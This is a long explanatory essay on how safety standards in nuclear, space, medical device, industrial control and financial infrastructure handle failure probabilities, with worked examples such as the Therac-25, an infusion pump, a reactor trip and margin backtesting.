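The design meets the owner's limit of 0.005 in one column but not in the other, and the columns differ only in an assumption about the sensors. Each row of causes is a minimal cut set, a combination of just enough failures to produce the top event. Listing these sets shows where a single failure can defeat the system.

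An event tree runs forwards from something that has gone wrong. Here, pressure in the vessel passes the danger point once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The first branch is whether the shut-off works, and the fault tree gives a probability of 0.0052 that it fails. If it fails, the next branch is whether a relief valve opens to vent the vessel. If that valve has a pfd of 0.01, the path on which both fail has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.0052 × 0.01 = 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one burst in about 190,000 years.

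Each probability along the path must take account of what has already failed. If whatever jams the shut-off valve always jams the relief valve too, the vessel will burst about once in 2,300 years, and the second valve adds almost no protection. Software is another weak point, and the makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine left programming errors out of their fault tree.

### How the estimates have fared

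In 1975, a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the Reactor Safety Study for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The study was the first to apply both kinds of tree systematically to nuclear power, and it estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. The group could not tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable.

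Two months later, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident therefore supported the study's account of what could go wrong, and the use of probabilistic methods spread. It gave less support to the study's estimates of how often accidents would happen. At the estimated rate, a melted core would have been unlikely in the few hundred reactor-years that American power reactors had accumulated, although a single accident is weak evidence about a rate.

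Estimates for the Space Shuttle were much further apart. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at between one in 100 and one in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At one in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 25 flights. The Shuttle fleet eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about one in 68.

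The managers' figure is not evidence against fault trees themselves, because it did not come from a careful analysis. Feynman quotes a NASA document stating that, because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1, and he asks whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. But an outsider can't tell from a figure of one in 100,000 whether it is based on years of records or on someone's wishes, and can't check it by watching a few dozen flights.

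### Submarines without probabilities

Touzet and colleagues report that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, does not use probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. It accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests. An X-ray of a weld would qualify, but a calculation that the weld will fail once in a million dives would not. If the evidence is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however well the shipyard did it.

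The programme began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It aims for "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. Separate groups control the design, the materials, and the building and testing, so that each can check the others. According to Eccles's presentation on safety culture, auditors examine each ship before its sea trials and inspect the facilities that do the work. A U.S. Navy presentation describes a similar programme for computerised steering and depth controls, with a requirements manual from 2004.

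According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average before 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Less than two months before losing its second Shuttle, NASA was studying the Navy's audits as a model for its own work (NASA, 2002).

This impressive record does not show that excluding probabilities made submarines safer, because the Navy also tightened its inspections, materials control and training. SUBSAFE also has a narrow task. Engineers can test whether a hull is watertight at a given depth, but no comparable test exists for many of the things that software must never do. Touzet and colleagues note that submarine engineers do use probability estimates to guide design changes for new hazards that lack such evidence, like lithium-ion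 battery fires.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, has a more basic objection to probabilistic risk assessment. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the jolt of its unfolding legs made the landing sensors signal a touchdown, and the software later responded to that signal by shutting off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. On this account, the sensors and software worked as designed, so a fault tree that listed only broken components would have omitted the accident, even with more accurate failure rates.

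Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), describes a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The analyst lists commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, such as stopping the engines before landing, and works out what could lead a controller to give them. The result is a set of design requirements, such as ignoring the landing sensors until the legs have settled, rather than a probability.

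Deliberate attacks are a related problem. Langner, a company that sells security software for industrial plants, complains that safety analysts often stop after checking single failures because two at once seem improbable. An attacker who knows the design can cause both failures on purpose, and multiplying their random failure rates doesn't give the probability of that.

Defenders of fault trees can accept much of this and still find them useful for ranking weaknesses. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which weaknesses to study and fix first. In the pressure-vessel example, the valve accounts for about 85% of the shut-off function's pfd. If the valve's true pfd were only a third of the estimate, the total would be 0.0023 instead of 0.0052. That is a large error when comparing the total with a limit, but the valve would still be the biggest contributor and the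 first thing to improve. Testing the valve every three months would help more than buying a third sensor.

A fault tree's ranking of causes is more reliable than its total failure probability, but it can still mislead if the tree gives a program an arbitrarily low failure rate or leaves out a cause nobody thought of.

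## How do medical device standards treat software failure?

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

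An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which keep the beam from firing when the set-up is wrong. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer wrote that software over several years, building on code begun in 1972 for another machine. Different parts of the program could read and change the same stored values without proper coordination, so the result sometimes depended on which part acted first, a fault called a race condition. In Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected a mistyped treatment setting within a few seconds. The screen showed the corrected setting, but the machine had not fully switched to it.

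AECL was slow to suspect the software. It blamed the second accident on a faulty switch. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible, and it repeated this after a patient in Tyler received one in March. A search for an electrical fault at Tyler found nothing, and the machine went back into service on April 7. Four days later it overdosed another patient. The Therac-20 turned out to have related software faults, which nobody had noticed because its hardware interlocks had prevented injuries.

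AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983, using a fault tree. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced the number of programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They also assumed that computer errors were caused only by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. In the tree, they assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". According to Leveson and Turner, the analysts justified neither number.

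Testing could not have produced such figures. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even if it never failed in that time, the 3/n rule would only put its failure rate below one per 900 hours, at 95% confidence.

After the accidents, AECL did a new analysis and gave every software event the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's record. Leveson and Turner's sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, likens this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. Other parts of the new analysis did not need a rate. For hazards that began with a software fault, the analysts did not count on the same software to limit the damage. A consultant who inspected the code for beam scanning and energy selection found no path that would make it misbehave, but could not be very confident about such complex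 code. AECL therefore added interlocks independent of the computer.

### From a fault to an injury

Medical device standards now use much the same reasoning, within a framework that otherwise relies on probabilities. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers everything from software to sharp edges. Manufacturers identify what could cause harm, estimate the risk, compare it with criteria set in advance, and reduce it if it is too high. They keep watching for problems once the device is in use. As in industrial safety, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

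Manufacturers often express the probability of harm as P1 × P2. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, meaning that somebody is exposed to a hazard. P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm.

Suppose a handheld monitor has a one in 1,000 chance each year of falling and breaking in a way that exposes a sharp edge. If one in ten such breakages cuts somebody, the probability of a cut is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 per year. The manufacturer can check the first figure by dropping monitors in a laboratory and the second by reviewing injury reports.

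If a programming error causes the hazardous situation, P1 depends partly on the probability that the software fails. The manufacturer usually has no good way to estimate that probability for a new program.

### What IEC 62304 assumes about software

IEC 62304, published in 2006 by the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the development and maintenance of medical device software. According to Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, the first edition stated that there was "no agreement on how to determine the probability" of software failures with traditional statistical methods. If software departing from its specification could cause a hazard, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability of that malfunction.

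When manufacturers sort software into safety classes A, B and C, they must assume that the probability of software failure is 1. The original rule was part of this procedure, but many people read it as applying to all risk estimates. A 2015 amendment removed the original wording, and the text now explicitly limits the assumption to choosing the safety class. Johner Institute concludes that manufacturers may use a more realistic figure for other risk estimates.

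The amendment also changed how safeguards affect the class. LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* explains that manufacturers could previously move software from C to B, or from B to A, by adding hardware protection outside it. They now start from class C and work through a decision tree, based on the risk that remains after all external safeguards. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the text of the amendment, defines the classes as follows:

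| Class | When it applies |
|---|---|
| A | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable once external safeguards are counted |
| B | The remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is an injury that is not serious |
| C | The remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury |

An external safeguard can be hardware, a separate and independent software system, or a healthcare procedure such as a second nurse checking the dose. A check inside the same program does not count. Manufacturers who dislike the classification can add a safeguard or redesign the device, then classify the software again. In slides published by Qualio, an expert working on the standard's next edition describes the 2015 change as "softening" the classification.

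The class determines how much work the developers must do and document. Class C requires the most tasks. For example, developers must write a detailed design for every unit of a class C program, which they don't have to do for class A.

IEC's *Medical device software* (IEC/TR 80002-1, 2009) is a technical report that gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software. Because nobody can accurately estimate the probability of systematic failures, it advises analysts to concentrate on finding software faults that could contribute to harm and points where the sequence of events could be interrupted. It says they should most often judge the resulting risks "on the SEVERITY of the HARM alone."

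That phrase slightly overstates the advice. In *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, a discussion on a forum for quality professionals, Manchikanti quotes later advice that analysts should also consider how likely harm is if the software fails. This lets them distinguish between two potentially fatal faults when one is much more likely to kill. So they should not try to estimate the chance of a software failure, but they should still estimate P2.

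IEC/TR 80002-1 also covers mistakes in the specification, which the 2006 wording left out. Leveson and Turner observe that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents have come from mistakes in the requirements.

### An infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate. Suppose its software could make it deliver a strong painkiller ten times too fast. The hazardous situation is a patient receiving the drug at that rate, and the worst harm is death. Nurses check patients regularly and can give an antidote, so the manufacturer estimates that 5% of such overdoses would be fatal. The manufacturer will accept at most one death in 100,000 infusions from this cause.

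The manufacturer assumes that the software fails. With nothing outside the software to stop the overdose, P1 is 1, and the estimated probability of death is 1 × 0.05, or one in 20 infusions, which is 5,000 times the limit. This figure describes the death rate if the fault occurred every time, not the rate anyone expects.

The designers could add a clamp, with its own flow sensor and electronics, that closes the tube when the drug flows too fast. Suppose tests show that the clamp fails to close once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The designers could also fit a smaller reservoir, so that a patient who receives all the drug in it at once has only a 0.5% chance of dying. The table shows the effect of each change.

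| Design | P1 | P2 | Estimated probability of death per infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump alone | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pump after another year of software testing | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pump with clamp | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Pump with smaller reservoir | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Pump with both | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000005 |

Only the last design meets the limit of 0.00001. Another year of testing may well make the pump safer, but it leaves the estimate unchanged because the manufacturer still assumes the software will fail. The estimate falls only if something outside the software stops the overdose, which lowers P1, or if the overdose does less harm, which lowers P2.

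The clamp's figure of one in 1,000 leaves out common-cause failures, which could occur if the clamp and the pump use the same power supply or take the maximum flow rate from the same mistyped entry.

These changes also affect the software's safety class. The pump alone needs class C software, and so does the pump with only the clamp, because its remaining risk is five times the limit and the possible harm is death. With both changes, this hazard alone would allow class A. The software might still need a higher class because of another hazard, such as stopping the flow of a drug that keeps the patient alive.

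### Does this overstate the risk?

Outside the classification procedure, many practitioners object to assuming that software is certain to fail. The Johner Institute points out that a program sold on its own, such as one that recommends medicines, has no hardware to which a manufacturer could add an interlock. If the manufacturer assumes that the program nearly always recommends the wrong medicine, the estimated risk will rarely be acceptable, however good the program is. A single successful test also disproves the claim that the program always fails. The institute adds that the probability of user error is hard to estimate too, yet nobody tells manufacturers to assume that users always make mistakes.

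It suggests that developers can reasonably claim a failure probability of at most one in 100 uses for newly written software if they follow good practice and their tests run nearly all of the code. For the pump with the clamp, this would reduce the estimate from 0.00005 to 0.0000005, well within the limit, and the manufacturer could keep the larger reservoir. So whether a device gets a second safeguard can depend on the failure probability assumed for its software.

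A run of 300 failure-free uses would support that claim at 95% confidence only if the uses were representative, and running nearly all the code does not ensure that they are. At Tyler, the failure depended on how quickly the operator edited the screen, so a tester who always typed slowly would not have seen it in any number of trials.

Defenders of the rule reply that critics misunderstand its purpose. In a comment quoted by the Johner Institute, Georg Heidenreich, who took part in the working group's discussions, says that the 100% assumption serves only to classify software and that the group did not intend it for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

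Other guidance does extend the assumption to risk analysis. A passage quoted on Atlassian Community, in a discussion of IEC 62304 and American guidance, warns that unrealistically low estimates for software can lead manufacturers to choose the wrong safeguards. It recommends setting the probability of failure to 1 when nobody can estimate it adequately. A manufacturer who believed AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹, for example, would see little reason to pay for an interlock.

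In Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, Christian Kaestner, a member of the team writing IEC 62304, takes a middle position. Kaestner considers a program that chooses among five drugs, where drug A causes an allergic reaction in 1% of patients. If the program fails by always choosing drug A, 1% of patients are harmed. If it fails by choosing at random, it picks drug A only 20% of the time, and 0.2% are harmed. Both calculations assume that the software fails, but the second also assumes that it then chooses each drug equally often. A programming error need not behave that way. One that always picks the first drug on the list could harm either 1% of patients or none, depending on whether drug A is first. Kaestner accepts that it is safer to assume the program chooses drug A every time.

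The objection is strongest for software sold on its own, where assuming a failure probability of 1 can make a good program look as dangerous as a bad one. For a device like the pump, the assumption mostly means the manufacturer must add a safeguard, which also protects against faults that testing missed.

Users in the forum discussion describe a common compromise in which they give every software failure the highest probability on their scale, then lower the score once they have added safeguards and tested them. One participant warns that outside reviewers may ask how the manufacturer arrived at the lower score.

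### Attackers do not follow a failure rate

Medical devices increasingly connect to hospital networks, so an attacker might change a pump's dose. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states that manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. The FDA contrasts this with the usual approach under ISO 14971 and recommends a separate security assessment alongside the safety assessment.

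Manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness. Before a device goes on sale, they can either assume the worst case and add suitable protection, or justify a lower rating that will hold throughout the device's life. The FDA also recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, delete or resend messages. The pump's designers would ask whether a forged message could change the dose, without estimating how often anyone might send one.

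Unlike ordinary software faults, attacks may not have a steady rate to measure. Attackers change their behaviour when they learn of a weakness, so last year's record may be a poor guide to next year. The FDA warns that if a hired tester can exploit a weakness now, a real attacker is likely to find it easier to exploit as the device ages. It also says manufacturers should design out any weakness in the US government's catalogue of weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

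Assessing exploitability still requires judgement, and the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they score it. The guidance also applies to devices that contain AI, although approving them raises separate questions about statistical evidence.

### Compliance without proof

None of these documents requires a mathematical proof that the software is safe. Manufacturers comply with IEC 62304 by carrying out the processes and tasks for their software's class. IEC specifies that assessors check this by inspecting the documentation and assessing the work. The standard's 2015 edition states that no known method can guarantee complete safety for any kind of software. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to judge risks against their own criteria. IEC/TR 80002-1 contains only advice, which its publisher does not intend as a basis for inspections.

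The FDA's cybersecurity recommendations are not binding, but a 2022 law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit certain security information, including a list of software components. The agency seeks "reasonable assurance" of safety and accepts that "no device is, or can be, completely secure".

IEC is preparing a second edition of IEC 62304, after withdrawing an earlier attempt around the end of 2021. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the new draft replaces the three classes with two levels, one roughly equivalent to class A and the other covering B and C. The draft also extends the standard to health software that is not a medical device, such as fitness apps. The first committee draft, in 2025, drew nearly 1,500 comments. In July 2026, Johner Institute reported that the working group was about to issue a second draft, and expected the final draft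 no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. Until then, manufacturers continue to use the 2006 standard as amended in 2015.

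## How do industrial control standards treat software failure?

Until the 1980s, a chemical plant's emergency shutdown logic consisted of relays, electromechanical switches wired together. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted they were fit for this work. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists the objections: software was harder to understand and check than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and it was easy to change, so an update might add new faults.

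IEC 61508, first published in 1998, set conditions under which plants could use programmable controllers for safety. Makers of controllers and sensors follow this standard, while the plant owners and engineering firms that assemble safety functions from these products mostly follow IEC 61511, the version for the process industry. Both standards require a calculated failure probability for the hardware and prescribed methods for the software. Neither uses the medical rule that software is certain to fail.

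### From a hazard to a target

Suppose a chemical reactor can burst if its pressure gets too high. The owner wants a high-pressure trip, a safety function that closes the feed valve when the pressure passes a limit.

People who design, run and maintain the plant start with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through the drawings section by section, combining properties such as pressure or flow with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". "More pressure" prompts them to ask what could raise the pressure, what would happen next and what would stop it. Suppose they find that pressure could rise because the ordinary control system wrongly closes the outlet valve, about once in ten years, or because the plant loses its cooling water, about once in five.

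The analysts then use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to work out how reliable the trip must be. The reactor already has a mechanical relief valve with a pfd of 0.01. If the cooling fails, the control system may also bring the pressure down, but the analysts must assume that it fails at least one time in ten. According to Lundteigen, nobody can justify claiming that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the minimum expected of a safety function. If the control system caused the problem, the analysts cannot count it as protection.

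| Cause | Times per year | Control system fails to correct it | Relief valve fails | Bursts per year without a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet valve closes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Cooling water lost | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | 0.0012 |

If the owner tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, a typical limit for a single type of major accident in the offshore industry, the trip's pfd can be at most 0.00001 / 0.0012, or about 0.0083, which puts it in SIL 2.

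### Hardware has to meet a number

The designers first propose one pressure transmitter, one controller and one valve. The standard's architectural limits may rule out this design before the designers calculate anything. In a similar SIL 2 design that Lundteigen works through, 85% of the transmitter's failures are harmless or detected, but the device is too complex for anyone to know all the ways it can fail. A single transmitter of this kind qualifies only for SIL 1, so the design needs at least two. One controller is enough because 95% of its failures are harmless or detected. One valve is also enough, even though its figure is 62%, because it is a much simpler device.

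Lundteigen describes these limits as "brake pads" on engineers' trust in the calculation, because optimistic failure rates lead to designs that are too simple. Under an alternative route, the designers could keep a single transmitter if its manufacturer had extensive field records. The certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 transmitters about 3.4 years. The designers must then allow for uncertainty in the failure rates, for example by using a 90% upper bound instead of the average. This raises the calculated pfd, so they may need a second transmitter after all.

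Suppose the designers fit three transmitters, and the controller trips the reactor when any two read high. One dead transmitter then cannot prevent a trip, and one false reading cannot cause a needless shutdown. Each transmitter fails dangerously, without anyone noticing, at a rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and technicians test all three once a year. At t hours after a test, any given pair has failed with a probability of about (λt)². There are three pairs, and the average over the test interval T comes to (λT)². If a share β of failures, here 5%, disables all three transmitters at once, the pfd of the group is approximately

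(λT)² + β × λT / 2 = 0.00438² + 0.05 × 0.00219 ≈ 0.0001

The feed valve has a pfd of 0.0044, like the shut-off valve in the earlier example, and the controller's hardware adds 0.0001. The total is 0.0046, below the limit of 0.0083.

This total does not account for mistakes in the program that compares the three readings and decides whether to close the valve, because the controller's 0.0001 covers only physical faults, such as a failed chip.

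### Software gets a grade

For the program, the standard prescribes a sequence of steps. Developers begin with precise requirements, such as Lundteigen's example, "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure." Others might require the trip to happen within half a second, or an invalid pressure signal to put the system into a safe state. The architecture then assigns each task to a part of the system, and the detailed design specifies the exact input channel for each transmitter and the output channel for the valve. After coding, the developers test individual modules, then the modules together, and finally the whole program against the original requirements. They also check the output of each step against the step before. A careful reviewer should notice, for example, if the program reads the wrong channel.

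Plant engineers usually build such a program by connecting ready-made functions from a certified library rather than writing it from scratch. ABB's manual for one of its safety controllers allows logic drawn as connected blocks for functions up to SIL 3, but charts of step-by-step sequences only up to SIL 2. If the engineers break certain rules, the programming tool will not load the program into the controller.

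Tables in the software part of IEC 61508 list suitable techniques for each step. "Highly recommended" (HR) means that developers must explain why if they leave a technique out. They can replace a "recommended" (R) technique with a similar one without explanation. A dash means that the standard makes no recommendation, and developers who use a technique marked "not recommended" have to justify it. For example:

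| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language that strictly checks types of data | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Checking or avoiding error-prone features of the language | – | – | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

The reactor trip's developers can therefore omit a formal proof without giving a reason. At SIL 4 they would have to explain the omission, but they could still comply with the standard. The hardware part of the standard is similarly flexible. Designers must choose at least one of six measures against design faults, and the list, which Lundteigen reproduces, includes formal methods, checklists and simulation.

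The resulting grade, called systematic capability, runs from SC 1 to SC 4. It expresses how confident engineers can be that design faults in a device will not defeat a safety function of the corresponding SIL, if they use the device as its safety manual instructs. A SIL is a requirement on a complete function, such as the trip, while systematic capability describes a part of it, such as the controller. A SIL 2 trip normally needs parts with SC 2.

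Designers can also combine two SC 1 parts and claim SC 2, if the parts are sufficiently independent and the function fails only when both do. This calls for caution when both parts are software, because Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together far more often than independent programs would.

Independent assessors then check the work, but their assessment does not produce a failure rate for the program. A checklist by The 61508 Association (2023) begins with evidence of conformance and of a software development plan. IEC 61511 requires an independent assessment before a plant starts up. According to Lundteigen, the assessors spend a few days preparing and one or two days on the visit and interviews, and check a selection of the main documents.

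### Does the split make sense?

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily, and software safety integrity as a part of it. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore find it odd that the standard's requirements on software are mostly about techniques. A program also takes on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the safety function it helps to carry out. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the program must therefore meet a reliability target, yet the standard never requires anyone to demonstrate that it does. They know of very few cases in which developers have shown this adequately to an assessor, and believe it should be routine.

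The reactor trip is allowed a probability of failure on demand of 0.0083. Its hardware accounts for 0.0046, which leaves 0.0037 for the program, or one failure in about 270 demands. By the 3/n rule, about 810 representative demands without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. A simulator that presents one demand a minute could run them in 14 hours.

The hard part would be choosing the test demands. They should include slow pressure rises from lost cooling and fast ones from a closed outlet valve, some with noisy or broken transmitters, about as often as these would occur in the plant. But the testing would take far less than the million years that Butler and Finelli calculated for aircraft controls.

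In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin objects to the technique tables. He argues that nobody has reliably shown that the prescribed methods cause better software, because the result depends on how well people apply them. "Formal methods" also covers many techniques, and a developer could claim to have used them whether an experienced engineer proved that a design meets its requirements or a summer intern did the same exercise while learning the software. Even a correct proof by the engineer would not help if colleagues later changed the design or coded it badly.

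Ladkin would rather require evidence about the product at each stage. Developers would have to show that the design meets the safety requirements, the source code matches the design, and the code running on the processor matches the source code. They would also have to show that errors such as dividing by zero cannot contribute to a dangerous failure.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a separate specification on mathematical techniques for software, identifies points in development where one could prove an exact property linking two items, such as a design and its code. It also acknowledges that software developed with the methods recommended in the 2010 tables can still fail while running, although other techniques can rule out many such failures.

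Defenders of the tables usually argue that disciplined development is the best evidence available. Lundteigen points out that a target pfd gives engineers little guidance on how to write software, and that the calculations omit some failures and rely on uncertain data. A SIL instead sets how much effort the work needs, and more demanding functions require stricter methods. The aim is to make the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the target pfd.

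But "negligible" is still a claim about how often the program fails. If it means a tenth of the trip's permitted pfd, about 3,600 failure-free demands would support it, which would take two and a half days on the simulator. The defence is strongest for functions that run continuously or have very strict targets, because nobody could test those for long enough. For a trip like this one, developers could follow the tables and also run the test, so Ladkin and Littlewood's criticism seems right.

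### Software with a history

Companies often want to use software that was not developed under IEC 61508. Ladkin knows of such software that is widely used for process control in Europe. The standard lets a developer argue that the software is "proven in use", meaning its operating record shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

The standard's guidance on the statistics is in an annex that Ladkin and Littlewood call sparse and sometimes misleading. Their maintenance-mode and GPS examples showed that a long record provides little evidence about conditions it does not include.

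A trip poses an additional problem because the program does its safety task only when the pressure rises. If 1,000 identical controllers have protected similar reactors for five years, they have run for nearly 44 million hours but, at 0.12 demands a year each, have faced only about 600 demands. Even with no failures, this supports a pfd no better than 0.005 at 95% confidence, and the program needs 0.0037. Yearly tests of the trip add more demands, but technicians may well use the same few test signals every time.

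Software also changes more often than valves do. Lundteigen notes that an upgrade can invalidate the data collected so far, so a manufacturer that improves its product regularly may never build up a long record for any one version.

### The third edition

According to Genorma, a service that tracks standards, voting on the final text of several parts of IEC 61508's third edition closed on 13 November 2026. Genorma still listed those parts as in development, with publication expected in 2027.

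Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* summarises the changes to the software part. The new text incorporates IEC's separate 2016 requirements for existing software and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. It clarifies the requirements on formal methods and refers to the 2024 specification. It also adds requirements for developers' tools and for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything that worked before. While designing the architecture, when changes are still fairly inexpensive, developers must analyse how the software could fail. The current edition places this analysis in the later safety assessment.

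Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* reports new explanations and examples in the annex on proven-in-use software, and its *IEC 61508-2 ED3* reports new requirements on common-cause failures. But the basic approach to software remains. According to the German standards body DIN, the draft still grades techniques against the systematic capability the software needs.

### When someone wants the trip to fail

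In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, which investigators named Triton, targeted Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result, and the product was certified for use up to SIL 3.

The attackers first took over a computer that engineers used to program the controllers. A physical key on each controller could block new programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. Triton then loaded code into the controllers' memory using a flaw the manufacturer did not know about. A built-in check shut the plant down safely that August, but only because a mistake by the attackers had caused a mismatch between processors in some controllers. Nobody was hurt, and investigators discovered the attack after the shutdown.

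Hardware failure rates would not have predicted this. The three processors protect against a broken chip, but anyone who can load a program can change all three at once.

An attack would also undermine the reactor calculation. The analysts assumed that the control system and the trip fail independently, but an attacker could disable the trip and then use the control system to raise the pressure, leaving only the relief valve to prevent a burst. Nobody knows how often such an attack would succeed, but at once in 1,000 years it would cause 0.001 × 0.01 bursts a year, or one in 100,000 years, which is the owner's entire limit.

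IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider security when they analyse hazards, but otherwise leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* indicates that this will remain so in the third edition, which refers readers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, the owner divides the plant's network into zones and gives each a target security level. The levels describe the attacker that the zone should withstand:

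| Security level | Kind of attack |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and motivation, by people who know industrial control systems |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and high motivation, by people who know industrial control systems |

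Each level brings stricter technical requirements. For example, SL 3 requires a second form of identification, such as a code from a separate device, for people who log in from an untrusted network, and SL 4 requires it on every network. Triton's makers had learned the private communication protocol of one manufacturer's controllers, so a plant that expects such attackers would need at least SL 3 for its safety system.

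Owners still have to judge who might attack them, and they have no record, like a valve's service history, to check that judgement against. They can rely less on that judgement by keeping some protection out of an attacker's reach. The reactor's relief valve works by a spring and has no network connection, so changing the controller's program cannot stop it from opening.

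## When does financial infrastructure accept a probability?

When somebody buys shares, the money and the shares change hands through systems the buyer never sees. A payment system moves money between banks. A central securities depository records who owns the shares, and a securities settlement system transfers them. In many markets a clearing house, also called a central counterparty, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither side has to worry about whether the other will pay.

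The international standards for financial infrastructure are the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, issued in 2012 by a body of central banks (CPMI) and a body of securities regulators (IOSCO). They accept stated chances of failure more openly than the medical and industrial standards do. One likely reason is that money can make up for most financial losses but not for a death. Another is that markets produce new prices every day, so some estimates are easy to check. Even so, finance backs its percentages with fixed rules, capital and legal certainty. A clearing house may set a deposit that proves too small on one day in a hundred, but a settlement system may not accept the same chance that a completed payment will be undone.

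### Deposits that sometimes fall short

If a member of a clearing house defaults, the clearing house has to meet that member's obligations. It protects itself with two kinds of margin. Variation margin is what members pay, at least once a day, to cover the losses on their positions. Initial margin is a deposit against any further loss between a member's last payment and the time the clearing house has closed out the member's positions.

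Under the principles, initial margin must cover at least 99% of the estimated range of future losses. Suppose a member holds €100 million of futures, and the clearing house would need one day to sell them. If the price falls by more than 4% on only one day in a hundred, the initial margin is €4 million.

Clearing houses have to backtest their models every day, comparing the margin they held with the losses that occurred. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model with exactly 99% coverage should still fall short on 2.5 of them on average.

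The number of breaches in a year varies by chance. If the days are independent, a correct model has no breaches in 8% of years and five or more in 11%. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so fails twice as often as it should, has five or more in 56% of years. It would pass a test that allowed up to four in the other 44%. A year of backtesting will usually expose a very bad model. Real breaches also cluster in turbulent weeks, which makes the count harder to interpret. Still, a 1% event happens often enough to count, unlike the one-in-a-billion failures that are too rare for software testers to observe.

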